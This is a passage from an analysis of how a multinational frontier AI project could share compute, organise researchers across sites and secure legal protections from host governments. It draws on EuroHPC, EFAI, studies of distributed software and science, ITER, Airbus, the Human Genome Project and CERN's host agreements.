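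A project's leaders would have to assign jobs to sites in a way that every member considers fair. Large training runs are the hardest to place, since they need a whole site for weeks or months. Rollouts, evaluations and synthetic data generation can stop and restart, so they can fill the gaps between bigger jobs. A sensible timetable would reserve time for large training runs first, then a guaranteed amount for researchers' experiments, and leave the rest for interruptible work.

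Members may also want a return in proportion to their contributions. EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, divides time on its machines roughly according to what each side paid. That is fair to the owners, but it would suit a frontier project badly. If five members each kept a fifth of the hours for their own researchers, the project's leadership would have none left for joint work. The project could let members keep a small fixed share and pool the rest.

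#### Crediting unlike chips

An hour on one accelerator can be worth several hours on another, depending on the job. Nvidia's H100 can do about 3.2 times as many calculations per second as the older A100, but it reads its memory only about 1.6 times as fast. Pre-training depends mainly on calculation speed, while producing rollouts often depends more on memory speed. A member that offered 10,000 A100s could therefore claim credit for about 3,200 H100s if the project used them for pre-training, and for about 6,100 if it used them for rollouts. Ruan and colleagues found that rollout speed varied by a factor of two to three across the mix of chips that such networks typically rent.

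The grid's solution would carry over well. The project could time each type of chip on a few of its own jobs and publish a score for each kind of work. It would also have to decide whether to credit members for machines they made available or only for work the machines completed. Counting only completed work could cause a member to lose credit because the leaders had sent its site an unsuitable job, while counting only availability would give members little reason to fix a site that was slow or often broke down. Crediting available hours, with deductions for missed reliability targets, seems a better compromise. The project would still need proof that the machines had done the work.

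#### When a member withdraws capacity

Losing a site that produces rollouts is a small problem. In Ruan and colleagues' system, each remote machine receives a batch of work on a fixed-length lease. If the machine disappears, the lease expires and another machine takes the batch. The scheduler also matches each machine's workload to its speed and connection, so a slow site can still take part.

A site's withdrawal from a pre-training run would do more damage, even with methods that let the remaining sites carry on. If one of five equal sites left, the others would take 25 per cent longer to finish the remaining work. If that site had 20,000 H100s and the run had 100 days to go, renting replacements at $1.50 to $3 an hour each, the range Denain and Wu use, would cost $72 million to $144 million. Finding 20,000 accelerators in one place at short notice would probably be harder than paying for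 them.

Members could agree to give notice of withdrawal longer than the longest planned run, and to pay into a reserve for replacement computing. The project could also put pre-training where withdrawal is least likely and send rollouts to sites where it is more likely. This would reduce the damage from a withdrawal, but give the host of the main training site more influence than the other members.

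#### Paying in time or in money

Computing time is an in-kind contribution, like the equipment that members of the fusion project ITER supply. Governments find it attractive because they spend the money domestically, and using a machine they already own adds little to the current year's budget.

An hour of computing time donated by a member is less useful to the project than the money it would cost. The project's leaders can spend money at whichever site is cheapest, or on salaries, data and electricity. They can use a donated hour only on that member's machine, and it is lost if nobody uses it that day. The project also has to agree on a price for donated time. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, 100 million hours could count as a contribution of anywhere from $150 million to $300 million, and every member would prefer the higher figure for its own machines. A project could avoid some of these problems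 by requiring a minimum cash contribution from every member and accepting computing time only above that.

### Europe's public machines

Europe has the largest pool of public computing shared by several governments. At the start of 2026, EuroHPC's supercomputers held about 30,000 accelerators, with some 27,000 more due. Each new machine is a joint purchase. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes LUMI-AI, which the French state-owned company Bull will build in Finland. EuroHPC and six countries are paying for it. It will use AMD chips, whereas Germany's Jupiter uses Nvidia's, so any project that draws on both machines will have to work with both kinds of chip.

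Around these machines, the EU is setting up 19 "AI factories", which offer computing and support to researchers and companies. *Europe's AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure* (Kapoor, 2026) puts total European investment in supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, says the plan would add as many as 25,000 H100 equivalents to existing supercomputers. According to interface, a European think tank, the factories are suited to training medium-sized models. It also found that research institutions dominate the groups that run them.

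The factories are separate centres, and work to connect them is at an early stage. In April 2026 EuroHPC opened a €12.5 million funding call to improve coordination between them, according to Scientific Computing World. This amount is about 3 per cent of the price of LUMI-AI.

Some projects already use several machines at once. OpenEuroLLM (2025), which is building open language models for Europe, announced that it had received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers: LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, Jupiter in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one accelerator, so 10 million would keep about 1,140 accelerators running for a year. OpenEuroLLM was the first AI project to get this kind of strategic access across several centres.

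EuroHPC usually gives out much less. Its fast lane for companies and researchers offers at most 50,000 GPU-hours (about six accelerators for a year), according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. The winner of its Frontier AI Grand Challenge will get up to 2.5 per cent of total capacity for one year (EuroHPC JU, 2026). If that means 2.5 per cent of all 57,000 accelerators, existing and planned, it would be about 12.5 million GPU-hours. The European Commission wants the winner to outperform the best current systems on a range of tasks, but with only that much computing, the winner would probably have to be very selective about the tasks.

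The seven planned gigafactories would be much larger. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the July call offers companies €10 billion and seeks another €20 billion from private investors. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, puts the amount committed at only about €1 billion. Haeck (2026) reports in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites.

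McNeil writes that the seven sites would more than double the EU's current computing power. The baseline for that comparison seems to include the 19 AI factories at their full planned size. RAND estimates that all of Europe had about 123,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding seven sites with 100,000 each would bring the total to nearly seven times that amount.

A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-class chips could complete about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, roughly half the computation used to train Grok 4, but only if one customer had the whole site. The think tank interface says an operator can either secure an anchor customer, often a frontier developer, or rent capacity on demand to many users. It thinks the EU's vision is closer to the first option, but the European Commission also promises access for researchers, small companies and the public sector. A multi-site project could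 be the anchor customer that a gigafactory needs, but smaller users would have to wait or go elsewhere during a large training run.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The newest attempt to pool public computing began on 2 December 2026, when seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. The Élysée lists the founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the laboratory will be non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years. Telecompaper expects it to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

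EFAI is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. It plans to openly study new AI designs, such as models of the physical world, rather than simply copy those suppliers' models. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes an earlier plan for a non-profit "European Frontier AI initiative", which had similar research aims and was probably a forerunner. EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS Research Institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

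*Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports a public contribution of 100 million GPU-hours a year, but this is not a confirmed commitment. The source is an AI-written summary, published without human review, of an article on the French site FrenchWeb. The figure is plausible, since it is about a fifth of what EuroHPC's existing and planned accelerators could supply if they ran all year.

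A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 million GPU-hours would keep about 11,400 accelerators running all year. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, the total would be:

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is less than a third of the computation used for Grok 4, and about a thirty-fifth of the rough estimate for a leading run in December 2026. Both figures overstate EFAI's position, because they compare its whole year of computing with one final run. If it spent a tenth of its hours on a final run, as OpenAI did in 2024, that run would use about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 30 times the computation used for Covenant-72B but about a thirty-fifth of that used for Grok 4.

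Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, an older model, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024, which is 86 million to 396 million GPU-hours. EFAI's entire annual supply would be near the bottom of that range. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly 150 times EFAI's 11,400. Even SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers Epoch AI tracks, had more than 50 times as many as EFAI.

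The total may also be lower because some of Europe's public machines still use A100s, which have about a third of an H100's calculation speed. If all the hours were on A100s, the total would fall to around 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

For a research laboratory, though, this is a lot of computing. It could run 10,000 experiments a year, each using 64 accelerators for six and a half days. At $1.50 to $3 an hour, the public computing would be worth $150 million to $300 million a year, compared with about €160 million a year from the private partners. EFAI would therefore get roughly half or more of its resources as machine time, which it couldn't use to pay salaries.

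When EFAI gets its computing time may matter as much as how much it gets. If the seven countries each supplied an equal share all year, EFAI would have about 1,600 accelerators in each country, which would suit small experiments and rollouts very well. But it would need the hours in one block to test a promising design at scale. 100 million GPU-hours is equivalent to using the whole Jupiter supercomputer for 174 days, so Germany would have to turn away most of the machine's other users for nearly half a year.

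## What distance costs a research organisation

Researchers are harder to spread across countries than computing work. A scheduler can send rollouts to whichever country has idle accelerators, but researchers often do not know in advance what they will need to ask, or whom.

### How separation slows joint work

Much of the contact between colleagues is unplanned. *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) cites a study in which software developers spent an average of 75 minutes a day in unplanned conversation. In another study it cites, engineers whose offices were more than about 30 metres apart talked almost as rarely as those many miles apart. A large single campus therefore loses much of this contact too.

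*Distance Matters* (Olson and Olson, 2000) reviews more than ten years of field and laboratory research, including research on teams that shared one room. People in these teams overheard when a colleague was stuck and went to help. They could point at a chart on the wall and everyone knew what they meant. Over time they built up common ground, which is knowledge that people share and know they share. *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) lists research linking distance to less common ground, less awareness of what colleagues are doing and more misunderstandings.

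Tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down, is also hard to share between sites. An engineer who has run many large training runs may be able to tell from the shape of a graph that a failing run will recover by itself. Someone at the next desk can learn this by watching and asking questions, but a colleague abroad may hear only that the run is continuing.

Questions take longer to answer across time zones. London and Toronto are five hours apart, so two offices that both work from nine to five overlap for three hours. Paris and San Francisco are nine hours apart, so their working days don't overlap at all. A problem that takes four rounds of question and answer could take those two offices four days, while two people in the same room might need an hour. A purely European project would mostly avoid these delays, but one that included Canada, Japan and Australia would not.

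Each office also needs its own managers, security staff and IT support. Teams in different offices that rarely talk to each other tend to build the same thing twice. Until April 2023, Google had two large AI laboratories, DeepMind in London and Google Brain, based mainly in California. Each developed its own large language models. Google then merged the laboratories to bring the work together.

### Dividing the work into modules

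A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so a group that grows tenfold has about a hundred times as many pairs who might need to talk.

Suppose a project spreads 100 researchers evenly over five sites. The 20 people at each site form 190 pairs, so 950 pairs share a site and 4,000 are split between sites. If any researcher might need to talk to any other, about four-fifths of the possible conversations are between people at different sites.

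The project can reduce this coordination by dividing the work into modules, which people can build separately as long as they agree how the modules will fit together. Ten teams of ten contain 450 pairs of teammates. If only the team leaders talk to other teams, they add 45 pairs. With two whole teams at each site, 40 pairs of leaders have to work across sites, instead of 4,000 pairs of researchers.

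Olson and Olson saw companies learn by trial and error to divide work into loosely connected modules and give each module to one site. One group did this with its software design after trying to design jointly across distant sites. A telecommunications company did well with more than 1,000 engineers at four main sites. The structure of its software had stayed much the same for over a decade, everyone knew who could change what, and all the sites followed one detailed process that took newcomers about two years to learn.

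A frontier AI project could not wait a decade for its design to settle. It would have to fix the boundaries between modules early, when it knew least about where they belonged, and any boundary that followed a national border would be hard to move later. Suppose one country prepares the training data and another writes the training software. A researcher who wants the data in a different form has to persuade people in both countries, and may work around the existing format instead. The programmer Melvin Conway observed in 1968 that organisations tend to produce systems that copy their own structure. A project with five national offices could end up with software in five national parts, whether or not that was the best design.

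The need for close contact also changes over a project's life. Herbsleb and Mockus cite an eight-month software project in which meetings and discussions took about half of working time in the first month and about 10 per cent in the last. Members could therefore bring researchers together to plan a new model and let some go home once the plan was clear. That would help less if each experiment changed the plan.

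### How much slower, and how much worse

The best-known measurements of delay come from Herbsleb and Mockus, who used records of individual software changes in two departments of the telecommunications company Lucent. In the department with offices in Britain, Germany and India, a change took on average about 5 days when everyone involved was at one site and 12.7 days when more than one site was involved. In the other, split between the United States and Ireland, the averages were 7 and 18 days.

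Distance may not be the only reason the work took two and a half times as long. Changes that involved several sites also involved more people. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, a study of Microsoft's Windows Vista, points out that the Lucent delay was no longer significant once the Lucent researchers accounted for the number of people and for the size, severity and spread of each change. But that adjustment may also remove some of the effect of distance, because an engineer may have to involve extra people when the expert is abroad.

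Herbsleb and Mockus also asked staff how often they had to wait for information or a decision. The 92 people who answered reported about two delays a month from their own site and about two from other sites. The local delays lasted 0.9 days on average and the distant ones 2.4. These people's own estimates suggest that distance made delays longer without making them more frequent.

Distributed work can be slower without being worse. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* compares thousands of components of Windows Vista, which a few thousand developers built in 59 buildings on at least three continents. Components with at least a quarter of their changes from outside the owner's location had about 10 per cent more failures in the six months after release, but the difference became negligible after adjusting for the number of developers. The two groups of components were similar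 in complexity and in how often they changed, so managers had not simply given distant teams the easy parts.

Microsoft had advantages that a new international project would lack. All the sites belonged to one company and had used the same tools and procedures for years, and on average one engineer made about half the changes to each component. An earlier study of Vista found that failures were strongly related to how many parts of Microsoft's organisation had worked on a component. Separate chains of command may therefore do more damage than separate locations, which favours a single employer with shared tools over a federation of national teams.

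Research projects shared between universities show a similar pattern. *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities did less coordination work, such as dividing responsibilities clearly or passing on knowledge. They also had fewer results, counted as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. In a statistical analysis, the lower level of coordination accounted for the poorer results.

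Nobody assigned these projects to one university or several at random, so harder problems may have attracted more partners. The study also cannot fully separate the effects of distance from those of differences between institutions. It found that coordination predicted success, which is its most useful finding for a government project because leaders can require and pay for coordination.

Olson and Olson describe six software teams that moved into shared project rooms. The teams produced twice as much per staff hour as their company's average and cut development time by two-thirds. But they had also received training in a new method and had no other projects, so sharing a room explains only part of the gain.

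Their laboratory tests better isolate the effect of distance. More than 70 groups of three people spent an hour and a half designing an automatic post office. Groups that worked remotely with only sound and a shared document produced worse designs than groups in one room. Remote groups with good video matched the designs of groups in one room, but spent more time clarifying what they meant and organising the work. The members already knew one another, and ninety minutes is too short to show what happens to a team over years.

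### Breakthrough ideas

A frontier project also needs new ideas. The largest study of distance and originality, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023), compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million scientific papers and 4 million patents.

They measured how far each paper replaced earlier work. Let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. The disruption score is

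D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 50 cite only the older work, D is 0.1. A score above zero means more later authors treated the new paper as a starting point than as an addition to the older work.

| Where the team members were | Papers with D above 0 | Patents with D above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One city | 28% | 67% |
| Several cities, one time zone | 24% | 61% |
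| Several time zones | 22% | 55% |

Most of this gap comes from differences in who works remotely and on what. A small gap remained after Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size, the individual authors and other factors. Of the papers by single-city teams, 20.4 per cent were disruptive, compared with 19.5 per cent for remote teams. For patents, the figures were 58.2 and 56.5 per cent. The remote teams' shares were therefore 3 to 4 per cent lower in relative terms.

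Scientists also helped conceive the research less often when they worked remotely. Statements of who did what on nearly 90,000 papers covered 21,373 people who had published with both single-city and remote teams. They helped conceive the research in 63 per cent of their single-city papers and 51 per cent of their remote ones, while their share of experimental work hardly changed. The drop was largest for less established researchers. In remote teams, two authors with equal citation records conceived the research together 33 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. In single-city teams, the figure was about 34 per cent regardless of the citation gap.

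Even with these adjustments, the direction of causation is uncertain, as Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* (2023) also reports. A team may bring in a distant specialist because it has already settled its main idea and needs help carrying it out. The kind of project would then determine the distance, and adjusting for the individual authors would not correct for that.

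In *Disrupting Science*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) came closer to testing cause and effect. They followed groups of authors who began at one institution and later separated, and compared their papers before and after the split, using nearly 13 million teams in all. After a split, a team was about 2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the most disruptive tenth, a drop of roughly a fifth from the average chance of about 10 per cent. A member's move may have coincided with another change, such as a promotion or a new research interest, so this evidence is not conclusive either.

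In the 2010s the effect faded and then became positive. Chen and colleagues attribute this to video calls, shared documents and other online tools, and found that being together mattered less for teams in countries with better broadband. But Lin and colleagues found a penalty in every period. The two studies define remote teams and disruptive papers differently, which may explain the conflict. *New Fundamentals for CSCW Research*, which revisits the Olsons' paper fifteen years later, describes distance work as normal in engineering, research and software. This shows that people have learned to work at a distance, but distance may still hinder their work.

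Disruption is also only part of what a frontier project needs. The 2001 paper that presented the human genome had a disruption score of −0.017, among the lowest 6 per cent, yet few would call that project a failure. Training a very large model similarly takes a great deal of careful execution. The penalty matters more for small groups looking for new methods, and the middle-power plans depend most heavily on these groups.

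### Three joint projects

Abecassis and colleagues name ITER, Airbus and the Human Genome Project among their precedents, but think AI would need a much faster and more agile organisation. These three projects divided their work in very different ways.

#### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU contributes about 45 per cent of construction costs and the others about 9 per cent each, roughly nine-tenths of it as components instead of money. Each member has its own agency, which orders parts mainly from domestic companies, and a central organisation has to fit the parts together.

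Members wanted their companies to learn how to build fusion reactors, so they often divided one component between several countries. Europe and Japan each made some of the 18 largest magnet coils, and Europe and South Korea shared the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel. This gave more countries experience, but it also required more production lines, and parts from different factories had to match. Some vessel sections arrived with edges too far from their specified shape to weld together as planned, so workers had to repair them on site.

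When ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to start in 2016. Under the 2024 plan, research begins in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039. The first construction estimate was about €5 billion, the official figure later passed €20 billion, and the 2024 plan added about €5 billion more. Nobody knows the true total, because members do not have to report what their components cost. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the total at $65 billion, about three times ITER's own figure.

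An independent management review of the ITER fusion project in 2013 blamed weak leadership, slow decisions and poor relations between the central organisation and the members' agencies, and called for a new director-general. Bernard Bigot took over in 2015 with more authority over technical decisions and a reserve fund to pay for design changes. Until then, one member might have to pay for a change that helped the whole reactor, so its agency had reason to resist.

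ITER would have been difficult for a single country too. Nobody had built a fusion reactor of this size, a nuclear regulator had to approve it, and the pandemic interrupted deliveries. The dates therefore cannot show how much of the delay came from dividing the work. The review argues more specifically against making a central team responsible for the result without giving it control over the parts.

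#### The Airbus A380

Airbus built sections of its A380 airliner in France, Germany, Britain and Spain, and assembled them in Toulouse. Each aircraft contained about 500 kilometres of wiring. Engineers in Hamburg designed the wiring for their sections in an older version of the design program CATIA than engineers in Toulouse used. Data did not transfer reliably between the two versions, so design changes at one site did not always reach the other. When workers in Toulouse tried to connect the sections, many cables were too short.

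Airbus sent German staff to Toulouse to rewire the first aircraft by hand. Deliveries fell about two years behind, and in October 2006 Airbus's parent company, EADS, forecast that the delays would reduce profits by €4.8 billion over about the next four years.

The fault was easy to trace to mismatched program versions, but Airbus's history explains why nobody had made them match. The company had been a partnership of national manufacturers until 2001. Afterwards it had a single leadership on paper, but its French and German branches kept their own tools, managers and loyalties and did not work as one company.

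#### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA. Twenty centres in the United States, Britain, Japan, France, Germany and China eventually took part. They divided much of the work by chromosome. Britain's Sanger Centre took several whole chromosomes, for example, while Japanese and German teams shared chromosome 21.

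DNA suited this division unusually well. A chromosome has a fixed order, so each centre knew where its part began and ended, and a mistake in one part did not spoil the others. The centres agreed on a common standard of accuracy and, from 1996, to publish new sequence within about a day. Publishing this quickly let everyone see who was keeping up and removed most of the reason to hoard data.

The Human Genome Project became more concentrated after the company Celera announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome first. The project's public funders responded by giving most of the remaining work to five large centres, four in the United States and the Sanger Centre in Britain. These centres could run machines around the clock and spread the cost of automation over far more DNA. The project published its draft in 2001 and finished in 2003, two years ahead of schedule.

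Funders could move work to the best centres because they contributed money and had not promised each country a fixed share. ITER's members could not easily have moved work on a half-built magnet.

### The price of fair return

The European Space Agency (ESA) has made national shares into a formal rule, usually called geographical or fair return. For each country, the agency calculates a return coefficient:

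return coefficient = the country's share of contract value / its share of contributions

A country that pays 10 per cent of the budget and whose companies win 8 per cent of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8. The ideal is 1, and the agency has to correct the balance if a country falls too far below it. Contracts for advanced technology count for more than routine ones, so a country cannot receive its whole share in routine work such as concrete and fencing.

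The rule makes it easier for a minister to justify paying, because most of the money comes back as work for domestic companies. Small countries have built space industries they might never have developed under open competition. But the agency sometimes has to choose a supplier for its nationality, and large contractors add unnecessary partners to meet the required national shares. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed the rule for fragmented supply chains and duplicated capacity, and recommended phasing it out.

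A fair-return rule would harm AI research more than data centre construction. Two countries can each build a good computing site to the same specification. If the rule also covered research, the project might have to assign the design of its training software to a country that was owed work instead of to the people who knew how to do it. It would be safer to apply the rule to buildings, equipment and electricity, and to hire researchers without national quotas.

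### What carries over to AI research

AI researchers work in short cycles, so waiting slows them proportionally more than it slows reactor builders. Suppose an experiment runs for two days and the team needs one answer from a colleague before starting the next. With the average waits that Lucent's staff reported, a cycle would take 2.9 days at one site and 4.4 days across sites. The extra day and a half is negligible for a reactor magnet that takes years to make, but over 100 days it would cut the number of experiments the AI team could complete from about 34 to 22. Researchers can reduce this loss by running several experiments at once, but they would still learn more slowly from each result.

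AI research also has an advantage over building reactors and airliners, because its products are code, data and weights, which colleagues anywhere can open at once. If a change in one office breaks the software, automatic tests can reveal it within minutes, whereas Airbus discovered during assembly that its cables were too short. The Vista results suggest that shared tools and clear ownership of each component can prevent most of the loss in quality. According to the experts quoted by Axios, data analysis appears to suit remote teams, possibly because people can divide it into smaller tasks.

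Secrecy removes part of this advantage. Abecassis and colleagues note that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents, so staff on a new project cannot learn the most useful methods from published papers. The project has to hire people who know these methods and have them teach the others. Security rules may then forbid staff to discuss the work over ordinary calls or see what other teams are doing, which removes much of the informal contact that was still possible between distant sites.

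Members may also hold back knowledge out of self-interest. Olson and Olson spent several years encouraging biomedical researchers to share data online, and many leading scientists declined because they feared someone else would get credit for a discovery. A government with a national AI company to protect would have a similar motive. The Human Genome Project dealt with this by publishing quickly, but a project with dangerous or valuable models could not publish everything. It could still require full sharing among its own staff and reward researchers for work that other teams use.

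#### Companies with several research offices

A research organisation can reach the frontier with major offices eight time zones apart. Google's AI division has its headquarters in London and much of its staff in California, and its Gemini models are among the best in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic also employ researchers in both the United States and Europe.

It is much harder to say how much distance harms these companies' research, because no public study seems to have compared the speed or quality of work within and between their offices. The companies also chose their locations to suit themselves, often to hire people who would not move, and a chief executive can transfer a project or close an office within weeks. Their success shows that dispersed research can work under strong central management, but not whether it would work in a treaty organisation, whose member governments would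 probably resist such transfers and closures.

#### AI agents

No one seems to have measured whether AI agents reduce the problems caused by distance either, though there are good reasons to expect them to help somewhat. An agent that can search all of a project's code, messages and experiment records could answer questions about a piece of code while the person who wrote it is asleep. It could also translate, summarise meetings and keep documentation up to date. If earlier online tools did remove the penalty that Chen and colleagues found, better tools might reduce the problems that remain.

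However, an agent cannot pass on what nobody has recorded, and people in different offices may still disagree about which experiment should get the computing time. Agents also produce more code and results for people to judge, so teams could spend a larger share of their day on the decisions that are hardest to make remotely. A project could test this with little effort in its first months by timing how long questions wait within and between offices, with and without agents.

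### One research hub with dispersed machines

Most of these problems come from separating people, so a project can avoid them while keeping its computers at several sites. Researchers already run jobs on remote machines. If all 100 researchers in the earlier example worked at a single hub, none of the 4,950 pairs would be separated by a border. The data centres would still need local staff for power, cooling, repairs and security, but most of their contact with the hub could follow set procedures. Olson and Olson found that this kind of loosely connected work could succeed at a distance.

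A project with a hub can still spend most of its budget elsewhere. In the plan by Juijn and colleagues, staff account for about a seventh of the cost. Buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure would cost €6.5 billion, which the project could spread over several countries. The largest share, for chips, would go mainly to foreign suppliers wherever the researchers worked.

Governments may reasonably object that these shares of the budget are not equally valuable. A finished data centre employs few people, and its chips are out of date within several years. The country with the hub gets thousands of highly skilled residents, the companies they later found and the students who learn from them. The other members would help pay for this while some of their best researchers moved away. Juijn and colleagues reply that a central hub can still share its benefits through open research, datasets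 and remote access to its models. That answers part of the objection, but the experienced people would still be in the hub's country, and the more know-how the project keeps secret, the less the other members would gain from its publications.

Secondments could bring some of the experience back to members. Members could send researchers to the hub for three or four years, with a guaranteed post at home afterwards. Unlike the short visits in CLAIRE's compromise, this would give researchers enough time to build something and finish it. The hub would lose trained staff every year, so it would also need a core of permanent staff.

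If members insisted on a second research office, the safest choice would be to give it a whole job. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* describes how Motorola learned the same lesson from a large software project across several countries, concluding that each site should have an entire product for its entire life. Evaluating finished models would suit a separate office. The evaluators need a copy of the model and a clear description of what it should do, but they don't need to sit with its developers, and some distance might make it easier to report that a model is not ready.

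## Host governments, export controls and civilian status

Even a project with a single research hub would have data centres in several countries. At each site, the host government controls the police, the courts, the border and the electricity supply. The other members need to know what that government could do to the site and what would stop it.

### What a host state can do

A host government's most drastic step would be to send in soldiers or police to take over the site. It could also order the grid operator to cut the site's power during a shortage, refuse a permit for new cooling equipment, call up staff for military service, or search the building and copy its disks. In some countries, including the United States and Britain, the authorities can demand data from a company and forbid it to tell its customers.

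Ordinary laws can hinder a multi-country project even when no government is hostile to it. European data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data out of the EU, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A project that trained one model in Germany, Canada and Japan could face three sets of rules on data, copyright and official secrets. Because the sites would share the same weights, the strictest rule at one site might limit all three.

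A government can also apply its laws to a site abroad through the company that runs it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data even if the provider stores it in another country. If such a provider ran the project's site in Finland, the site would have to deal with both Finnish and American law.

### How CERN limits its hosts

Governments usually limit a host's powers in two steps. A founding treaty creates an international organisation, and the organisation then signs a headquarters agreement with each host. CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), requires such an agreement with every country that hosts one of its laboratories. Switzerland's is the *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955). The table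 compares the Swiss agreement's main protections with what they leave open.

| Host's power | CERN's protection in Switzerland | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Officials need the Director-General's consent to enter, and CERN's documents are inviolable | Switzerland may still take precautions for its own security |
| Seizure | CERN's property is immune from requisition, confiscation and expropriation, wherever it is and whoever holds it | Equipment that CERN uses but does not own |
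| Lawsuits | CERN is immune unless its Council waives immunity | Contractors need another way to settle disputes |
| Military service | Foreign staff are exempt from Swiss service | Swiss staff are exempt only if both sides put them on a short list |
| Censorship | Switzerland may not censor official communications | Private messages |
| Power cuts | None | The agreement has no article on electricity |

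The Swiss Federal Tribunal has upheld CERN's immunity from lawsuits. In *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*, a group of contractors asked the court to annul an arbitration award that gave them 45 million of the 430 million Swiss francs they had claimed. The court refused to hear the case because CERN was immune.

An AI project would need some protections that a physics laboratory could do without. Its agreements with host governments should cover electricity, as the United Nations' 1947 agreement with the United States does. Under that agreement, if services to the UN's New York headquarters are at risk, American authorities must treat the headquarters' needs as equal to those of essential US government agencies.

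Ownership would matter too, because immunity from seizure covers property that belongs to the organisation. If a member lent the project time on a national supercomputer, the project would own the weights and data stored there but not the machine, so the host could take the machine back without confiscating the project's property. To deal with this, a project could lease machines for fixed terms or own the accelerators it uses for its largest training runs.

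The biggest gap in CERN's legal protections is the exception for national security. Switzerland kept the right to take any useful precaution for its own security, provided it consults CERN as soon as circumstances allow. The *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004), which extends CERN's protections to its work in other member countries, has a similar exception and doesn't require a government to consult CERN where that is impracticable. CERN's hosts have little reason to use these clauses because its results are public, but a government that believed a frontier model could break into its power grid would have a strong reason. Members of an AI project could ask for a narrower exception, under which a government would have to give written reasons and its measures would expire after a set number of days unless the other members agreed to extend them.

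A host government might break its agreement with the project. CERN's members can take disputes with one another to the International Court of Justice, and a three-person tribunal can hear disputes between CERN and Switzerland. Such cases can take years, so a ruling would probably come long after a host had copied the model's weights. Host agreements are much better at preventing everyday interference by police, tax offices and courts than at stopping a government from seizing a site.

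### One organisation under two legal systems

CERN's site has straddled the border between Switzerland and France since 1965. National law still applies there, despite CERN's immunities. The Swiss Federal Council's *Agreements with France and CERN on the law applicable to companies* (2012) explains that Swiss law applies on the Swiss part and French law on the French part.

Contractors at CERN whose staff worked on both sides of the French-Swiss border, such as cleaning or maintenance firms, had to follow two sets of employment rules under one contract. In 2010 the two countries agreed that a contractor would follow the rules of the country where most of the work was to be done. Emergency services needed a separate agreement before they could respond quickly across the border, and the two governments and CERN signed it only in 2016, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs'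 *Signing of the agreement between Switzerland, France and CERN on mutual support* (2016).

CERN took about half a century to settle these details between two friendly neighbours. An AI project with five hosts would have more to settle and much less time. It could start with one common protocol for all members and use the host agreements only for local matters, such as land, electricity and fire services. At CERN, the host agreement prevails if it conflicts with the common protocol. For an AI project's weights, the common protocol should probably prevail, so that no host could negotiate weaker protection than the others.

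#### Leaving

Withdrawal rules give the other members time to react. A CERN member that gives notice remains a member until the end of the following financial year, which is at least twelve months away. Switzerland can end its headquarters agreement with CERN only after talks on revising it have failed, and it must then give two years' notice. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the largest would be 25 times as large by the end of those two years, so the remaining members could train a successor at another site before they lost this one.

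The treaty also has to settle who keeps the project's assets if it closes. If CERN closed, its members would divide any surplus in proportion to what they had paid. Members of an AI project could divide its machines in the same way, but not its weights, because any member that kept a copy would have the whole model.

### The 1946 argument for dispersal

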